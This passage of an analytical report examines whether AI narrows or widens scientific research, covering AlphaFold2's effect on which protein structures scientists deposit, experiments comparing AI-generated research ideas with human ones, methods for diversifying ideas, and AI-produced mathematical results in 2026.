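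| Kind of deposit | Full coverage against none | Top quarter of coverage against bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | +40.8% | +14.3% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +63.8% | +21.3% |
| New shapes of the same protein | +41.3% | +14.5% |
| First structure in a group of similar sequences | −48.8% | −23.0% |
| Structure with a new fold | −62.0% | −31.5% |

The figures in the last column are more reliable because few proteins have coverage near zero. The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time didn't increase, and the proteins that scientists did solve tended to be closer to ones with known structures. In earlier theoretical work, Gans predicted a similar pattern for AI that scientists use themselves.

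Mohnen and Gans found a weakness in part of their own evidence. When they repeated the analysis as if AlphaFold2 had been released in 2016, first structures for proteins with high coverage still fell. Part of the fall therefore began before AlphaFold2, as scientists used up the easier targets. A group of similar proteins can have only one first structure, so the easiest groups to study run out first.

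Cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging technique, may also have affected their comparison. It improved quickly for reasons unrelated to AI and made it easier to solve the structures of large proteins and those embedded in cell membranes. AlphaFold2 tends to have lower coverage of these proteins, so a surge in their first structures would make high-coverage proteins look relatively neglected. Mohnen and Gans adjust for protein length, membrane proteins and earlier use of the technique, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

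Mohnen and Gans's results conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that novelty held up best where AlphaFold2 is confident. The samples may explain some of the difference. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that Swiss-Prot listed before 2017, so they could miss proteins from newly sequenced microbes that Sun and colleagues would count as novel. They also compare proteins with each other, so they can't detect an increase in first structures that affected all proteins equally. Nobody has applied both methods to the same proteins.

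Their findings are easier to reconcile with Hill and Stein's, which concern other biologists. If a prediction already gives a good first picture of a protein, a structural biologist has less reason to spend $100,000 determining its structure by experiment, while a cell biologist has more reason to study what the protein does. Fewer first experiments on protein structures needn't mean that science as a whole is studying fewer proteins. But they may leave future AI systems with less to learn from. Mohnen and Gans warn that laboratories have little incentive to supply structures from remote protein families that would mainly benefit those systems.

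Hill and Stein cite another study, by Jerry Qian, which found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts very well, especially when few other scientists needed the structures. Hill and Stein see little sign of this shift across the field. AlphaFold2's average confidence score for the proteins that experimenters solved fell by only one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten.

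### Other explanations for the bend

Cryo-electron microscopy is a weaker objection to Sun and colleagues' result. Its use grew over many years, so it doesn't easily explain why the trend changed in 2021. The technique also helped most with proteins for which AlphaFold2's predictions are often less confident, whereas the trend changed among proteins with high-confidence predictions. Sun and colleagues left out research on COVID-19, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out effects from laboratories reopening or from the arrival of other protein models.

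The early part of the bend may reflect more finished projects, with changes in which proteins scientists chose coming later. According to Hill and Stein, a typical team deposits a structure 11 months after collecting its data, so scientists had chosen many of the proteins they deposited in late 2021 and early 2022 before the predictions came out. AlphaFold2 could still have affected these projects by helping teams finish ones that had stalled. The archive records only successes, so if a laboratory attempts ten novel proteins a year and AlphaFold2 raises its successes from two to four, measured novelty goes up even though the laboratory's choices haven't changed. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024, near the end of their data, more than 60% of deposits came from experiments begun after the release.

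A new protein is also a limited kind of novelty. Sun and colleagues can count a protein as novel even if its sequence is 65% identical to that of a protein whose structure is already known, but proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always have the same overall fold. A laboratory can solve many such proteins with the same methods and without asking a new kind of question. The studies show which proteins scientists picked from a known list, and provide little evidence about whether AI would help them think of things that aren't on any list.

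### What made AlphaFold2 unusual

AlphaFold2's confidence scores fit Sun and colleagues' description of it as frontier-expanding. In Hill and Stein's data, the scores are almost the same on average for proteins with an experimental structure (87.8) and those without (87.5). For an unsolved protein, the prediction may be the first useful picture of its structure.

AlphaFold2 could do this because it relies on two kinds of data. Experimental structures are scarce and concentrated among popular proteins, but DNA sequencing has produced hundreds of millions of protein sequences, including many from organisms that few people study. Mohnen and Gans found that coverage rises strongly with the number of related sequences but has almost no relation to a protein's distance from the nearest protein with a solved structure. AlphaFold2 therefore helps with proteins whose structures are unknown, provided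 that their sequences have many known relatives. It is less reliable for proteins with few relatives of any kind.

Structural biologists had a second, plentiful source of data that covered the gaps in the first, which few fields have. They also had a shared archive in a standard format and a blind contest that showed how far they could trust the predictions. DeepMind then published predictions for obscure proteins as well as famous ones. Scientists could look up a prediction without first deciding the protein was worth the effort, whereas a chatbot answers only the questions people think to ask.

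These advantages may explain why AlphaFold2 seems to have widened at least some research, while Hao and colleagues found that AI papers across the natural sciences cover less ground than others. Even other protein predictors may not share all of them. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, told Scientific American that his biggest question about a newer system, ESMFold2, is how well it handles proteins very different from known ones (*New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*). His team had found that the first version wasn't especially good at unusual structures.

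## Experiments on research ideas generated by AI

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape, but a biologist still decides which protein to study and why. A language model can propose what to study, so researchers can run experiments on how AI chooses research directions. They can give an AI system a set of papers, collect its ideas, and compare them with what human scientists wrote.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. Experts in natural-language processing, the part of computer science that deals with text, wrote research ideas, a language model wrote others, and reviewers scored them without knowing which were which. The reviewers found the model's ideas highly novel but often less feasible. In a 2025 follow-up, the team carried out ideas of both kinds to test them. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ideas that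 had scored highly for novelty did not hold up in testing.

Both experiments scored ideas one at a time, so they couldn't show whether ideas were becoming less varied overall. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for consumer products, AI ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank among the best 10%, but were also more similar to each other. Later experiments on scientific ideas have therefore measured whole sets of ideas.

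### Five papers in, one idea out

Tang and Yang (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas, from lithium-ion batteries to insurance claims, across 12 fields. They drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from 2020 to 2025, gave AI systems the titles and abstracts, and asked for one new study per set. This produced 219,655 usable ideas.

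Each system paired one of five language models with one of five frameworks, which are programs that organise the model's work. The simplest framework sends the model a single request. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its idea over several rounds, while ResearchAgent has it develop a problem, then a method, then an experiment. In Agent Laboratory, a simulated postdoc and doctoral student discuss a plan, and in Co-Scientist, hypotheses compete in a tournament. All five frameworks prompt the model for novel ideas, and Agent Laboratory's instructions call for one that is "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

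Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from each idea and human paper, then embedded the results. In the table, a distance of 0 means that two texts' embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means that the texts are unrelated.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas or papers in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
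| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Impact score, based on citations | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers used to measure breadth are the starting papers. The other measures use later human papers that cite at least one of the five.

AI ideas were less spread out than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were very slightly more spread out, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, AI ideas there stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did.

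Of the ideas, 90.4% contained a new method, but only 10.5% contained a research question that was absent from the five starting papers. One set of starting papers dealt with how neural networks can detect links between distant nodes in a graph. From these papers, the five frameworks generated PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five ideas address the same problem as the papers, and three combine random walks with polynomial methods, both of which appear in the papers.

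### How much of the gap comes from the set-up

An idea built from five papers may sit near their centre by construction, so measuring distance from the centre can make a small extension of one paper look bolder than a combination of several. Suppose two starting papers lie 2 units apart on a line. An AI system combines them and lands 0.8 from their midpoint, at a right angle to the line. A human scientist cites only one of them and lands 0.5 beyond it on the line. The human paper is farther from the centre, at 1.5 compared with 0.8 for the AI idea, but it is only 0.5 from the nearest starting paper, while the AI idea is 1.28 from either one.

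The same problem affects breadth. Ideas that each blend five papers will tend to be closer together than individual papers are, because averages vary less than the things they average. The experiment compares ideas that a system had to base on five given papers with papers whose authors could start from anything they knew. A fairer test, which nobody ran, would ask human scientists to propose a study from the same five abstracts.

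The human papers also described finished work, so the researchers had time to drop the original plan, follow a surprising result or add a collaborator from another field. Reducing every text to a question and a method removes differences in format, but not what people learned while doing the work.

The result on next year's topics deserves little weight as evidence about exploration. Tang and Yang defined the research frontier as the 10% of keywords that appear most often in a field's papers the following year. An agent that proposed excellent work on neglected subjects would do badly by this measure, and one that followed the crowd would do well. The human authors also had an advantage, because their papers came out later than the starting papers, while the agents could only look up literature that already existed. (The models may have seen later papers in training, which would work the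 other way.)

The impact score is an even weaker measure. An unwritten paper has no citations, so the score for an AI idea is the average citation record of the 20 most similar human papers. When Tang and Yang tested this proxy on 16,500 human papers, its rank correlation with a paper's own citations was 0.155, so it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks. In the main comparison, they compared the proxy for AI ideas with the actual citations of human papers, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

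There is also no human baseline for the 10.5%. A typical scientist who follows up five related papers may also keep the question and change the method, since most published research does not open a new problem. The labels are rough as well. When three language models judged whether an idea's question was new, any two disagreed roughly 17% of the time, more often than new questions occurred in the main results.

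The narrowing is not confined to small models. Four of the five models tested are small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters and freely available weights, but GPT-5.4, the one large commercial model, produced the narrowest ideas. Their breadth was 0.518, against 0.585 for the corresponding human papers. GPT-5.4 was also the only model whose ideas matched human papers on the impact score. Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with it, all based on papers from 2022, so this is limited evidence that a stronger model gives better but less varied ideas.

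The finding on breadth is the most useful of the four because it held for every framework and model. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because no human group worked from the same five papers.

### A preference for joining things together

Another experiment comes closer to giving people and AI the same task. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, began with 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models, asked for a new idea, and compared it with the idea in the real paper.

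They then sorted every idea by the kind of gap it set out to fill and the kind of contribution it made, with seven categories for each. People spread their ideas fairly evenly over the categories, but the models kept returning to the same ones:

| Kind of idea | Human papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is that two literatures, methods or kinds of evidence are disconnected | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
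| The contribution is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of one-sentence summaries of AI ideas and 2.35% of summaries of human ideas. "Replace" was the main verb in 0.92% of the AI summaries and 9.13% of the human ones. Human researchers were more likely to find one faulty part of a method and replace it. The two models also resembled each other more than either resembled the human author, even though different companies built them.

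This pattern should make us careful with scores for recombinant novelty. A model that answers every request by connecting two literatures could score very well even though it generates every idea the same way.

The prompt may encourage this habit by asking for gaps across several papers, but Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried other wordings and found the same preference. It is harder to correct for their choice of earlier papers, which they picked to fit the human idea. Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on a combined measure of how central an idea is among the earlier papers and how evenly it resembles them. This is nearly the reverse of what Tang and Yang found, probably because of the order of selection. The papers that researchers pick first become the centre, and the ideas that determined the choice end up close to it. Distances from starting papers are therefore poor evidence in both studies.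 The categories are more convincing because they don't depend on such a centre.

### Hypotheses for a scientist's own puzzle

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, some background, and the authors' hypotheses. The team then gave 26 models only the puzzle and background, and asked each model for the same number of hypotheses as the authors had stated.

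The team invited 112,101 authors to judge the results, and 6,749 took part. Each saw up to five AI hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. After removing careless and incomplete answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings. Using authors as judges is a strength of this design because they know their puzzle better than anyone else, but they also knew that the hypotheses came from AI.

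The title refers partly to null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. In one example, the puzzle was how the political mix of a person's social-media feed affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the feed for six months would make no difference. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and the reasoning model o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan the person was.

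Authors proposed a null in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, nearly all of them in fewer than 0.4% of cases. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors proposed a null, none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction or access to the web didn't close the gap.

The difference is clear but small in absolute terms, at a few papers per thousand. Some of it may come from knowledge that the models lacked. Authors often have preliminary results before they write down a hypothesis, and a paper that predicts no effect may come from a laboratory that had already failed to find one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this. Still, nulls matter for the choice of directions because they tell other scientists where not to look. (The study left out most mathematics, where AI has refuted conjectures that experts widely accepted.)

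The team found that the 19 ordinary chat models gave similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave a significantly wider range, and the team found no significant difference in variety between their hypotheses and those of human authors.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show equal diversity, since a comparison of seven models with one group of humans could miss a moderate gap. The team ran formal equivalence tests for several other null results but doesn't report one for this result. The reasoning models also differ from the chat models in age, size and training, so those differences, rather than reasoning, may explain why their answers were more diverse.

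### Why the two studies disagree on variety

Tang and Yang found that AI ideas were narrower than human ones, while Bao and colleagues found that some models matched people. The results probably differ mainly because Bao and colleagues asked their models to answer a question that a human scientist had already chosen, whereas Tang and Yang's agents had to choose both the question and the method.

Research ideas can vary in the questions they address and in their answers to each question. If we measure variety as variance, these two parts add up. Suppose human ideas have a variance of 4 between questions and 1 between answers to the same question, for a total of 5. Suppose also that an AI system's answers are just as varied as people's, but its questions have a variance of only 2, for a total of 3. An experiment that lets people and the AI choose their own questions would find this difference,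 but one that assigns the question would not, because it would measure only the variance between answers, which is 1 for both.

Bao and colleagues deliberately removed the differences between puzzles by measuring each hypothesis by its displacement from its puzzle in the embedding space. This was a sensible way to study answers, but it doesn't show how widely AI would range if it picked its own puzzles. Tang and Yang's finding that only 10.5% of AI ideas had a new question fits this explanation, though it would be stronger evidence if we knew the human figure.

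The two teams also used different models. Bao and colleagues tested reasoning models including o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, while Tang and Yang mostly used small open models. A direct test would run the same models on both tasks, one with the puzzle supplied and one without. If the explanation is right, a reasoning model should match people when the puzzle is supplied and fall behind them when it isn't.

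A scientist who brings a question to a reasoning model may get as wide a range of answers as colleagues would give, but a laboratory that lets an agent choose the question has less reason to expect such variety.

### Who picks from the list

A varied list of ideas widens research only if someone pursues the unusual ones. Bao and colleagues estimated what made an author more willing to pursue one AI hypothesis than another. An extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis therefore had to be about 2.6 points more novel to make up for being one point less probable.

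Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses of any kind, even though they rated the hypotheses' quality about the same as other scientists did. The difference in willingness was small, at 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists in a field.

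Scientists who prefer probable hypotheses aren't necessarily being timid, since a hypothesis that is likely to be true is also more likely to be worth the work. The authors also only said which hypotheses they would pursue. But their preference could explain why AI-assisted research is narrower even though AI suggestions are diverse, because scientists may discard most of the variety when they choose. Foster and colleagues found much the same caution among chemists long before chatbots existed.

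It isn't clear that letting an AI judge choose among hypotheses would help. The team asked three AI systems to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and none of the correlations with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The AI judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. The judges also favoured AI hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists never rated their own hypotheses against the AI ones, so there are no human ratings to compare with these scores, but the two judges' averages for the same human hypotheses differ by 1.84 points, which is reason enough to distrust them.

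In frameworks such as Co-Scientist, a model ranks competing hypotheses and discards the low-ranked ones. If the model rates typical AI ideas as highly novel, the framework will keep them.

To do better, Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses about biology, the model agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 69% of the time. They compare this with independent conference reviewers, who agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers, mostly in other fields. A model trained this way would also learn scientists' current tastes. If it were trained on their willingness to pursue ideas, it would learn their preference for familiar ones.

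### Trends in 39 million papers, and a simulation

To see whether the literature was changing in the same direction, Bao and colleagues examined 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They checked every sentence of every abstract for statements that something had no effect or made no difference. The share of abstracts with at least one such statement had been rising, perhaps because reforms encouraged scientists to report failed predictions. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share fell sharply in both fields, and more so in medicine.

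They also embedded the papers and tracked each field's centre and radius, the average distance of its papers from the centre. After 2022, both fields' centres moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. In medicine, the radius grew briefly and then shrank.

The timing is suggestive, but the analysis doesn't separate papers whose authors used language models from the rest. In medicine, the pandemic could also explain the changes, since the surge in COVID-19 papers in 2020 and their later decline could shift both the centre and the radius. The team tested whether polishing by a language model could explain the missing nulls. They had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the rate of null statements didn't change. However, abstracts describe results as well as hypotheses, and two people who read a sample of the null statements couldn't reliably tell which of the two each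 one described. The rise could come from different questions, different results or different reporting.

The team's simulation explores what might happen if AI made research faster but more uniform. Many studies each estimate the size of an effect. Some of their error is private to each study, and some is common to all of them because they use the same tools. If B is the bias that all studies share, σ² the variance of one study's error, ρ the correlation between studies' errors and n the number of studies, then the expected squared error of their average is

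error = B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

Adding studies shrinks only the last term. If ρ is 0.2 and there is no shared bias, a hundred studies are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only five.

In the simulation, greater use of AI increases n, but also ρ, the shared bias and the share of null results that nobody publishes. Knowledge, defined as 1 minus the average error, peaks when AI does part of the work. With full automation, knowledge is 0.56, or 0.76 if the team switches off the suppression of null results. The best share of AI is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies and gain little from more.

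Bao and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it can't be more than that. They assumed that the benefit of AI tapers off while its harms keep growing, so a peak in the middle follows almost automatically. Their model concerns how accurately researchers answer questions, not which questions they choose. Its useful lesson is that ten thousand AI-assisted studies may be less informative than they look if one AI model shaped them all, because the studies wouldn't be independent.

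### Ways to widen the ideas

Literature search is the simplest remedy. Tang and Yang credit it with moving ideas further from the starting papers, because the framework that made a single request couldn't search and stayed closest to them. They write that the other four could all search, but their supplement describes a search step for only two:

| Framework | Search step in the supplement | Distance from starting papers | Breadth |
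|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | No | 0.265 | 0.546 |
| ResearchAgent | No | 0.313 | 0.570 |
| AI Scientist | Yes | 0.320 | 0.548 |
| Co-Scientist | Yes | 0.328 | 0.563 |
| Agent Laboratory | No | 0.382 | 0.541 |

If the supplement is right, the framework whose ideas moved furthest from the starting papers didn't search at all. Agent Laboratory's ideas were far from the starting papers but close to each other, giving it the lowest breadth. Its prompt may explain both results. In every field, from parasites to partial differential equations, it told the agents to specify which machine-learning models and datasets to use, which would pull ideas away from the starting papers and towards machine learning.

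Giving models more to read doesn't seem to help either. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave two models the full text of the earlier papers instead of the abstracts, the models' mix of ideas moved slightly further from the human mix. Search may help a model avoid repeating published work, but there is little evidence that it widens a set of ideas.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a model's ideas more varied. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses than chat models. But Chen, Zhao and Cohan ran the same two models with and without reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison, and found that reasoning made the ideas more alike. With reasoning, the share of ideas about connecting separate literatures rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in the other. Both findings may be right, since a model can propose many different mechanisms for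 a given puzzle and still propose the same kind of project when it has to find the puzzle itself. The second finding is more relevant to choosing research directions, although it comes from only two models.

Mixing ideas from different systems makes them modestly more diverse. In Tang and Yang's data, two ideas from the same framework were 0.554 apart on average, and two from different frameworks were 0.572 apart. This increase closes about 40% of the gap with human papers. Mixing language models increased diversity by a similar amount.

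A more direct method is to coordinate the suggestions. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that researchers who consult the same model separately may get the same advice. In a pilot with 24 AI researchers, two pairs received nearly identical suggestions, and all four people were in effect told to work on measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

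Their system, DivAlign, builds a detailed profile of each researcher from their papers and generates five ideas for each person. It scores how well each idea fits the researcher, then hands out one idea per person by choosing the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already given to someone else.

Suppose a researcher's best idea has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's idea, while the second-best has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are 0.62 and 0.70, so the researcher gets the second idea and gives up only 0.02 in fit.

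In a test with 95 AI researchers, DivAlign lowered the average similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, while keeping 99.9% of the fit. The average similarity across all pairs fell much less, from 0.303 to 0.294, so DivAlign reduces near-duplicates more than it increases variety across the whole set. It can only choose among ideas that the language model has already produced, and in this test the same model judged how well they fit. Using it also requires someone who can see what every researcher has received, which is easier to arrange within one institute than across a field.

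When Xu and colleagues used a stronger model to generate ideas without coordination, its suggestions were more alike than the weaker model's, with a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.689. This agrees with Tang and Yang's result for GPT-5.4. Chen, Zhao and Cohan didn't find this pattern. Two of their strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to the human mix of ideas. It is unclear from these results whether better models widen research by themselves, but coordination reduced duplication with both models that Xu and colleagues tried.

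DivAlign makes AI suggestions differ from each other, but all of them could still fall in areas where many people already work. Sourati and Evans (2023) developed a method that steers AI away from those areas. Scientists would still have to act on what it finds, and the researchers Bao and colleagues surveyed were least willing to pursue the hypotheses that least resembled their own.

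## The problems AI solved in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics was the one field where Tang and Yang's agents had ideas as varied as people's. Its results are also easier to judge, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line, whereas a reviewer of an AI-generated idea for a study has to guess how the study would turn out. During 2026, AI systems solved problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. The results were often more novel than the methods, and people had posed nearly all of the problems.

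### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so about 9% led to a result. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

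*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of all the problems it tried. The 372 problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

The problems the model failed to solve could be as informative as those it solved. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it selected the problems. With the full list of 4,000 problems, researchers could estimate how far each one lay from known results and see whether the model's success rate fell with distance. Comparing that rate with how often people solve such problems unaided would show whether the model is a data-reinforcing or a frontier-expanding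 tool in Sun and colleagues' sense.

### A ranking by mentions

Problems that one company picked are a poor sample of mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, instead ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any one of those earlier years was four.

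A count of mentions favours old problems with well-known names and problems in large fields. It also includes papers that only assume an answer, as many do with the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't measure how close a problem was to being solved when AI arrived, and it can't include questions nobody has asked yet.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of problems for importance, which includes how central a problem is to its field and how far its consequences reach. Leech and colleagues count results on 90 of the 500 in OpenAI's release. The list has its own weakness, since its assessments of importance came partly from models made by OpenAI and its competitors.

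Even so, both lists are evidence against the suspicion that AI only solves neglected problems. That suspicion was reasonable earlier, when Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to mark about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as solved, but mostly by finding solutions already in the literature.

The evidence doesn't support another common belief, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Disproving a conjecture takes only one counterexample, which a computer may find by trying many candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21%.

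### Which ideas the proofs joined

Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a space that looks flat from close up) with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave over long periods). He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". This is substantial recombinant novelty, because the borrowed tool solved the problems and didn't merely add an unusual reference, but both solutions rely on the same tool.

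In other cases the model departed from the usual approach. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, stayed open because the usual approach required a certain type of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula.

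A result can also go much further beyond known work than its proof does. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1 lie on the centre line, at 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. OpenAI's model ruled them out wherever the real part is above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

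The mathematician Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result "that no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Yet Leech and colleagues tentatively rate its originality as "nothing much". The manuscript includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison work together.

### The Riemann hypothesis

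Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, Rubinstein had run all of it through two independent checking programs without an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

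The proof starts from an analogy with function fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Decades ago, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, using a function that vanishes several times over at the points one wants to count. Checking how many times a function vanishes requires derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the chain's length at about √x for an estimate at x, so an estimate at a million needs about a thousand links. Claude suggested that length. The rest of the argument uses several other parts of number theory, then analysis to turn the estimate into a statement about zeros.

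In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by sorting its steps, and those of four other computer-checked proofs, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest range, equivalent to an even spread over 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. The other four were OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and three that people had found, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

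Five proofs can't establish a general difference between AI and people. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, assigned the steps automatically from the names of files and the results in them. A complete Lean proof also has to include any background theorem that the standard library lacks, so some of the 12 fields may reflect gaps in the library.

In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. The map better fits Tao's second possibility. Any judgement of its originality is provisional, however, because people are still working out how the proof works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem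 is true".

The Riemann hypothesis is also useful evidence because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, argues in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the earlier successes, by contrast, might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

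### Answers that experts didn't expect

Two results in theoretical computer science contradicted what many experts believed. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ steps. Researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the exponent is exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means on the order of a billion steps, compared with a hundred million if the exponent were 2.

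The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume that solving 3SUM takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this assumption with a method that takes at most about n^1.9992 steps, and refuted a similar assumption about finding shortest paths. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. With a billion numbers, the change in the exponent alone saves under 2% of the steps, so the result matters for theory rather than practical speed.

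Bao and colleagues found that language models rarely predict that an expected effect will be absent. Searching for proofs limits the harm from this tendency. A model can learn from thousands of papers to assume that 3SUM needs n² steps, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false claim. Repeated failure to prove a claim gives the model, or the people running it, a reason to try to disprove it.

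Other results only exploited known methods. The rank of an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, measures how rich its set of fractional solutions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit.

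### Solving problems and posing them

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and David Hilbert listed his tenth problem in 1900. Open problems of this kind have exact statements, and mathematicians have already judged that the answers matter. An AI system that solves one has produced a result far from existing work, but someone else chose the question. When Tang and Yang let AI agents propose their own studies, only about a tenth of the ideas had a new research question. The mathematical results don't contradict that finding, because OpenAI gave its model the questions.

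AI came closest to posing questions when it chose which intermediate theorems to prove. Each choice amounts to asking a question, although the larger problem determines which theorems would help. The solution for Hilbert's tenth problem, for example, depends on two other new theorems from the same release. Computers can also generate conjectures outright, though it is harder to judge which ones are worth studying. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures in graph theory in the 1980s, and mathematicians later proved or refuted many of them.

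Mathematicians disagree about how long people will keep this role. Nicholas Williams wrote to Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls a paper in which the real work was finding the right definitions, and the rest more or less followed from them. Sauer thinks retreating to whatever still looks like a human skill would be a mistake, because the list of such skills will keep shrinking.
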